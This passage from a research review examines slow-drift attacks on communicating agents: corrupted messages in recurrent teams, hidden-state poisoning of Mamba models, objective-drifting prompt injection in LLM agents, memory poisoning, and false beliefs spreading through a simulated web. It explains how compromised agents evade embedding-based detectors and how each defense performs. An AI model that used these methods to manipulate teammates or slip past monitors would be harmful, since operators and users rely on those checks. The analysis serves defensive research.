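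The researchers varied the probability that each message was altered. One attack added random noise. The other three altered messages to make the receiver's best action less likely. Of these, one picked the worst of ten random messages, and two used the network's gradients. For each setting, the researchers trained five models and ran 500 episodes, measuring how many steps the team needed to finish. They published ADMAC's overall lead only as curves, without exact figures.

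A further test, with 30% of messages altered, separated the effects of ADMAC's two parts. The structure without the reliability estimator gave a little protection in some cases, and adding the estimator gave a good deal more. Against slow drift, the closed memory would probably matter more than the estimator, which can accept slightly biased messages.

Yu and colleagues separated the messages in ADMAC so that the estimator could reduce the effect of each one, and they did not present ADMAC as a defense against drift. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026), a paper on a different way to encode messages, likewise describes ADMAC as a classifier that identifies malicious messages.

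The drawback is that an ADMAC agent cannot remember what it was told. In Food Collector, it can head for the coordinates a teammate sends, but if the broadcast stops before the agent arrives, it has no record of them. The design is useless in the running example, because all the information about the target comes from messages and the receiver has to add it up.

Teammates can make up for some of what a receiver loses when its memory is closed to messages. Each teammate can keep a record of what it has seen and send its current conclusion at every step, so that the receiver can combine the latest conclusions each time. This takes more communication, and the receiver loses a teammate's information when that teammate goes out of range. Agents with closed memories also can't pass on what they heard earlier from others. This stops a lie from spreading through honest teammates' memories, but it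 also stops useful news from spreading.

Even if an agent's memory is closed to messages, error can still accumulate outside it, for example in the agent's position. Suppose the agent gives equal scores to stepping left and right, and a compromised teammate adds 0.2 to the score for right at every step. The probability of stepping right rises only to 55%, but after 100 steps the agent is on average 10 cells to the right of where it would have been. The agent may be able to detect the displacement from its own observations.

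### Two memories

A receiver could keep two memories, one built only from observations and one that also includes messages, and use the first to correct the second. No known experiment has tested this in recurrent agents that exchange messages.

The closest proven version comes from Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*. Their agents try to find out which of several hypotheses is true. Each agent keeps a local belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule from its own observations, and an actual belief, which also uses its neighbours' messages. At every step, for each hypothesis, an agent with enough neighbours does the following:

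1. It updates its local belief from its latest observation.
2. It discards the f highest and f lowest of its neighbours' actual beliefs.
3. It takes the smallest of the remaining beliefs and its own local belief.
4. It rescales the results so that the probabilities of all hypotheses add up to 1.

Taking the smallest value lets one agent's evidence against a false hypothesis spread through the network. Trimming prevents a compromised neighbour from ruling out the true hypothesis by reporting a belief near zero. The agent also recomputes its actual belief at each step from its neighbours' latest beliefs, without using its previous one. Neighbours send complete beliefs rather than changes to add up, like teammates reporting where a target is instead of how far it has moved.

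Mitra and colleagues proved that every honest agent becomes certain of the truth in the long run, even if up to f of its neighbours are compromised, know everything and coordinate their lies. The proof requires that, for each pair of hypotheses, enough well-connected agents can use their own observations to tell the two apart. If f is 1 and any agent cannot tell a pair apart, at least three others must be able to. The true hypothesis must also stay the same throughout.

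Resilience to compromised agents slows learning. Without compromised agents, the network rules out a false hypothesis at least as fast as its best-informed agent could alone. If some agents are compromised, the network is only guaranteed to match the speed of the least informed honest agent that can separate the hypotheses. If the best-informed agent gains 0.3 units of evidence per step and the least informed gains 0.02, the guaranteed time to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 rises from about 23 steps to about 345.

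The receiver needs a different correction when the target moves. Suppose the receiver in the running example now sees the target at every step, but with a typical error of 5 m. The observation memory holds the latest sighting, and the message memory adds up the medians. At each step, the receiver moves the message memory part of the way towards the sighting before adding the next median. The table gives the errors after a long attack, assuming independent noise in sightings and medians.

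| Correction per step | Drift | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 m | 1.7 m | 4.3 m |
| 10% | 2.0 m | 1.6 m | 2.5 m |
| 20% | 1.0 m | 1.8 m | 2.1 m |
| 50% | 0.4 m | 2.9 m | 3.0 m |
| 100% | 0.2 m | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |

Even poor sightings greatly reduce the drift, because their errors change from step to step while the attacker's bias stays the same. The best correction is about 9% without an attack and about 20% under attack, so a network trained only with honest teammates would tend to learn too weak a correction.

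The receiver could also use the difference between the two memories as a warning sign. But with a correction of 20%, the message memory is off by 1 m on average, and the receiver would need hundreds of steps to distinguish this from sighting errors of 5 m.

### When the attacker makes the receiver forget

A memory that can forget gives an attacker another target. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found that some short inputs make a language model lose information it read earlier. Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of network that carries a fixed-size memory through a text. A transformer, the more common design, can look back at the earlier text itself. Mamba's update is

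h_t = A_t·h_{t-1} + B_t·x_t

where x_t is the current input. A_t plays the part of the retention factor, but the network computes it from x_t. An input that makes A_t small therefore erases part of the memory, and a large B_t·x_t then fills the space.

In the test, a model read the summary of a scientific paper, then a short disruptive phrase, then six other summaries, and answered true-or-false questions about the first summary. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers, Mamba's score fell from 0.24 to an average of 0.09 across seven different phrases. Five of the seven caused a statistically significant loss. A transformer of similar size, SmolLM3-3B, stayed at almost exactly 1.

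The comparison is uneven because Mamba started with a low score and because SmolLM3-3B, unlike Mamba, had been trained to follow instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no comparable state-space model with such training. Jamba, a much larger model that combines both designs, kept its near-perfect score when given the same phrases. But in a separate test, similar phrases raised the success rate of instructions hidden in Jamba's input from 49% to 74%.

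None of these models was part of a team, but the mechanism matters for receivers whose forgetting depends on messages. An LSTM also computes its forget gate from its input, so a compromised sender might erase honest information as well as add false information. Taking the median of numerical messages would limit one sender's influence on the gate, but text normally reaches a language model without such a safeguard. An attacker could also deliberately trigger resets that respond to suspicious messages. A reset schedule based on time or on the receiver's own observations would be harder to exploit.

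In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) built a classifier that detects erasing phrases by examining Mamba's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word). It can check a document before any other model reads it. They tested it on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: unchanged, with malicious phrases added, and with harmless phrases of similar form. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of malicious documents found with the share of alarms that were correct.

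| Phrases in the test | F1 score for whole documents |
|---|---|
| Also used in training | 99.3% |
| One phrase left out of training at a time | 96.9% |
| A whole group of similar phrases left out | 91.6% on average, 82.2% for the hardest group |

For individual tokens, the score was 95.9% when training had included the same phrases. The document scores use the best alarm threshold for each test, which an operator facing new phrases would not know. They also come from a collection in which a third of the documents were malicious. The published figures imply that the classifier flagged about 0.4% of harmless documents in the easiest test and 9% in the hardest. If only one résumé in 1,000 were malicious, even the lower rate would produce about four false alarms for every malicious résumé.

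Le Mercier and colleagues tested CLASP only on résumés and only against attackers who did not know about the classifier. CLASP also relies on the unusual activity that an erasing phrase causes within a few tokens. A slow-drift attacker spreads its influence over many ordinary-looking messages, so a good score on this test is no evidence that CLASP would detect such an attack.

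## Do teams of language-model agents drift in the same way?

Teams of language-model agents drift only partly in the same way. Errors do build up in agents that keep rewriting their own memory, even when nobody attacks them. But experiments with attackers in teams have mostly shown a falsehood spreading among the agents within a few rounds and then staying. No known experiment has followed a small, steady bias from a compromised teammate through many rewrites of a receiver's memory.

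### What plays the part of the hidden state

A language-model agent remembers by rereading its context before each reply. In a short conversation, the context contains every earlier message word for word. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes recall within the context as perfect, but adds that models find information less reliably in the middle of a long context than near either end.

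A full transcript keeps every message separate, while a hidden state merges them. An early lie stays in the text, but so does the honest evidence against it. An agent could reread the transcript and notice that one teammate always errs in the same direction, which a receiver that has added a hundred medians to one number cannot do.

Long tasks outgrow the context, and the agent then replaces the transcript with a shorter summary, a step that developers call compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now do this routinely and well before the context is full. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) writes the process as an update rule:

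z_{t+1} = z_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t), if the result fits within the budget B

z_{t+1} = C(z_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t); B), if it does not

Here z_t is the context, ⊕ appends the latest action and observation, and C is the summariser. After a compaction, the new context is the agent's only record of the past. The next summary combines the previous summary with whatever has happened since, as *RECAP* (2026) describes.

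Updating an agent's memory with a summariser has the same form as updating a recurrent network, with teammates' messages among the observations. An error survives only as long as the summariser keeps copying it. A summariser can also turn a hint into a firm statement, which corresponds to a retention factor above 1.

Many agents also keep notes outside the context and retrieve a few relevant ones for each task. These notes behave like a transcript if the agent never edits them, and like a summary if it merges and rewrites them.

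### Slow Drift in a short conversation

Zhang, Zheng and Chen tested teams of agents that answer a question together over several rounds. In each round, every agent reads the question and its neighbours' messages from the previous round, then writes a new message. The team usually chooses its answer by majority vote. In the Slow Drift attack, a compromised agent keeps its messages close to those of the honest agents but leans further towards a wrong answer each round.

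G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for agents whose embeddings are unusual. Zhang, Zheng and Chen proposed using the model's confidence instead. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and evenly spread probabilities mean that it is unsure. Their defense averages the uncertainty of a message's least certain tokens, then either blocks low-confidence messages or tells the receivers to give them less weight.

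The table shows the share of correct answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, for teams built on the small open model LLaMA-3.1-8B. In the obvious attack, the compromised agent argues openly for the wrong answer.

| Defense | No attack | Obvious attack | Slow Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 21.4% | 36.6% |
| G-Safeguard | 68.0% | 42.4% | 43.4% |
| GUARDIAN | 67.0% | 34.2% | 32.6% |
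| Confidence | 68.0% | 62.4% | 62.8% |

Gradual persuasion made the attacker harder to detect but not more harmful, since the obvious attack did more damage when there was no defense. G-Safeguard nearly doubled accuracy under the obvious attack but added only 7 points under Slow Drift, and GUARDIAN slightly lowered accuracy under Slow Drift. Even so, accuracy with either defense was about the same under both attacks, so an attacker would have gained little by persuading gradually.

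A theorem explains why embedding-based detectors miss such messages. Suppose a detector gives every honest message a score of at least γ, flags only scores below zero, and changes its score by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings. Any message within γ/L of an honest one then passes. Training on obvious attacks tends to make γ large, so an attacker's messages can be farther from honest ones and still pass. In the tests, Slow Drift messages were an average distance of 0.176 from honest ones, only slightly more than the 0.152 between honest agents who disagreed.

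The confidence defense had an advantage because the researchers designed their attacks to evade detection by embeddings but didn't design them to sound confident. It did less well against the study's two other subtle attacks, with accuracies of 48.6% and 46.8%. Across all three subtle attacks, undefended teams lost an average of 26 points with LLaMA, 11 with Qwen3-4B and 12 with GPT-4o-mini. All three models are small, and much stronger ones were available by 2026.

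The study's most useful result on slow drift is how long the warning signs last. The next table shows how well two signals separated compromised agents from honest ones, averaged over the three subtle attacks. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 appears to mean guessing. "Pruning" means blocking low-confidence messages before they spread.

| Round | Embedding, no pruning | Confidence, no pruning | Confidence, with pruning |
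|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Unlike the honest teammates in the running example, honest agents in a conversation repeat parts of what they have read, so their messages become more like the attacker's until the difference between them disappears. A receiver that keeps trust scores over time would therefore get its best evidence in the first round, and its judgement would get worse if it waited for more.

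More connections speed up this mixing. In random networks where each possible link existed with probability 10%, the attacker steered the final decision in 16% of cases. This rose to 28% with half the possible links and 48% when every agent was linked to every other. But sparse networks also give honest agents fewer chances to correct one another.

These results show a falsehood spreading and the evidence against it fading, but not accumulation in the sense of the drift equation. Zhang, Zheng and Chen followed the warning signs for only three rounds, and they did not compare sending a biased message repeatedly with sending it once.

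### Objectives that shift over a longer task

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that unfold over more turns, though on single agents, not teams. In the "objective drifting" tests, the attacker plants false content in what the agent reads, such as the pages of an online shop. Over up to 15 turns, the attacker tries to draw the agent away from the user's instruction, which might be to prefer cheaper products. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. Of the two defenses, one repeats the user's instruction in every round, and the other uses a trained classifier to look for malicious instructions in retrieved text.

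| Model | No defense | Instruction repeated | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 69.0% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5.3% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The choice of model mattered more than either defense. However, the undefended rates for GPT-5.1, Gemini and Claude match 14, 3 and 1 successes in 19 tests, so the exact figures may be based on few cases.

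Repeating the instruction pulls the agent back towards something it can trust, as the occasional sighting of the target does in the running example. The classifier, which examines retrieved text for malicious instructions, cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 7.8%. This suggests that the attack was not slow drift in the strict sense, because much of the false content must have been recognisable by itself, unlike a report that is 1 m too high.

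Jiang and colleagues did compare a single-message attack with one spread over several turns, but for a different goal, getting the agent to carry out an extra task. Spreading the attack out raised the success rate from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1, while neither version ever worked on Claude. Success also rose with the number of turns allowed. But extra turns give an attacker more attempts, each adapted to the agent's last response, so the increase doesn't prove that the effects of early nudges add to those of later ones.

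### Summaries that get worse without an attacker

The clearest evidence of accumulation comes from an experiment without false messages, reported in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, that GPT-5.4 solved every time without a memory. The model then wrote itself notes on the lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles. When it updated its notes after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% (10 of 19) by the tenth round. When it wrote its notes from the whole set in one update, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing. Both methods used the same correct solutions, so the piecemeal updates must have caused the drop.

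(The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles failed, but the main text reports 54% as the share still solved.)

A larger test used 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts. Average accuracy was 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. Choosing puzzles the model had already solved slightly inflates the 58.5% figure, but it cannot explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%.

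Zhang, Lin and colleagues also varied what the model could do to its notes. The table gives accuracy after 400 steps.

| How the model kept its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, and could see the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

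Hiding the earlier notes while the model wrote new ones raised accuracy from 50.0% to 70.0%. Old errors had been shaping new notes, the kind of feedback a retention factor describes. The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but in these figures banning rewriting alone raised accuracy by only 7 points.

Stronger models showed the same pattern when they had full control of their memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without a memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so its memory still helped at the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished at 18%, 10 points below its score without a memory. Measuring from the highest point of a noisy curve exaggerates the fall, but all four models tested declined.

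Most of these errors came from lost detail and overgeneral rules, so they did not push the agent towards any chosen answer. But rewriting alone can sometimes push the memory in one direction. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After several summaries, the agent's memory records that the user loves very spicy food.

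Lam and colleagues also propose a remedy, with a proof sketch but no experiments. The agent keeps an unedited log and corrects its memory against it every N steps. As with timed resets of an adding memory, errors then build up only between corrections. If each rewrite adds at most ε of error, the total stays within about N·ε, plus any error the correction leaves.

A log protects only against errors the agent introduces when it rewrites its own memory. The log records what teammates wrote, whether or not it was true, so if one teammate's messages are all biased in the same direction, correcting the memory against the log won't remove the bias.

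Other tests also show that rewriting loses information, but not that the loss keeps growing. In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters read a long document containing twelve facts and compact its memory along the way. The model recalled about 95% of the facts when it could search an archive, but between 33% and 56% when each new summary replaced the last. Recall was worst with the most frequent summaries, but the model lost roughly half the facts at every frequency, so much of the loss may happen in the first few summaries.

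*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) comes closer to an attack, because the researchers put false details into the material that an agent used to rewrite its memory. Altering details in 40% of the turns lowered final recall from 76% to 60%, while altering 20% had an effect within the variation between runs. Without any rewriting, the agent recalled only 14%, because its size limit cut off most of what it had seen, so an agent with little room cannot avoid the risk by refusing to summarise. The recall score counts surviving facts and does not measure whether the false ones biased the memory in one direction.

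The harm may be small on realistic work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five compaction methods with three frontier models on long research and programming tasks. Earlier compaction had no measurable effect on the performance of the two models with million-token contexts. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the smallest context, did worse when compaction came earlier. Methods that discarded more text lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points. One possible reason for the good results is that a coding agent can check its memory against a trustworthy source by reopening its files, whereas an agent can't do this for information it has only from its teammates' messages.

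### One bad memory among several

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, use the term "memory drift" for a different problem, in which a single false or misleading stored memory changes what an agent does. Their detector learns from cause and effect:

1. Before deployment, the researchers rerun an agent from the same point with one retrieved memory either intact or cleaned of suspicious content. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result.
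2. They record whether cleaning the memory changes the next action, stops an attack, stops a rule violation or rescues a failed task.
3. They train a model with 7 billion parameters to predict these four outcomes from what the agent knows before it acts.
4. In use, this model scores every retrieved memory, and a second model rewrites those whose highest predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

With agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, the detector found 55% to 73% of harmful memories on three test sets while flagging 10% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples and asked to judge the same memories, found 40% to 56%.

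Pan and colleagues then ran three kinds of attack on three other test sets. Without a defense, 20% to 77% of attacks succeeded. With DriftGuard, 3% to 6% succeeded, and the defense added about 1.5 seconds per task. With SMSR, the sampling defense that Sharma had tested with good results, 15% to 53% succeeded. The agents retrieved only four memories at a time, so a sampling method had few to sample from.

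DriftGuard's training examples change one memory at a time, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this misses interactions among several memories. Slow drift would operate through such interactions. Suppose five memories each bias the agent slightly towards the same wrong choice, and any four of them are enough to cause it. Cleaning one doesn't change the choice, so the training procedure labels each of the five harmless. The low attack rates are therefore evidence about single poisoned memories, not about accumulated bias.

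Removing a bad memory may also come too late. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that an error in memory can influence an agent's later work, which the agent then stores as new experience. These new entries may remain after the original is deleted. An agent with a permanent store also has no episode end at which everything can be cleared.

### False beliefs that outlast their source

Errors can also persist outside any agent's memory. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built groups of six agents, in which one agent promoted a made-up claim to the other five for ten rounds. The agents exchanged messages, kept private summaries and searched a simulated web. The promoter published articles there, and so did any honest agent that came to accept the claim. The researchers used 540 claims, from the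 ordinary, such as a band gaining a new member, to the impossible.

The table shows how often models accepted the claims when asked directly, and how often the honest agents accepted them after ten rounds, averaged over three network shapes. GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models date from April to July 2026.

| Model | Asked directly | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
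| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

In these runs, the promoter used the same model as its audience. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B played the promoter in a sample of 100 claims, acceptance was 30.6% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Opus 5.

To test persistence, Yu, Wang and colleagues silenced the promoter at round 5 in groups based on two models with 8 billion parameters. By round 10, acceptance had moved by at most 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. In groups where the promoter stayed active, final acceptance was at most 2.6 points higher, so the effect had levelled off and was not accumulating. However, the agents could answer only "accept", "reject" or "uncertain", so the results would not show a belief growing firmer.

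The test also doesn't show that memory caused the agents to keep believing the claim. The promoter's articles stayed online, and every agent searched for the claim again in each round, so agents kept receiving false information after the promoter fell silent. Further tests with Qwen3-8B suggest that the articles were the main cause. Acceptance reached 85.0% with web search alone and 27.5% with conversation alone, and adding private memory to conversation raised it only to 29.8%. Agents with only private memory accepted 6.6% of claims, but they had no source for the falsehood. To measure persistence in memory, researchers would have to remove the articles and messages after the agents had accepted a claim.

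The shape of the network mattered less here than it did for Zhang, Zheng and Chen. For most models, final acceptance was similar in all three networks. The shared web may also explain this, because an article reaches every agent that searches, whoever that agent's neighbours are.

Corrections reduced acceptance of the false claim more than warnings did. In Qwen3-8B groups, acceptance was 84.4% without a defense and 79.7% with a standing reminder to think independently. It fell to 57.1% with refutations posted on the web from round 6, and to 27.8% with a correction sent directly to every honest agent. Both kinds of correction require someone who already knows which claim is false, and a team under a slow-drift attack may not have anyone who does.
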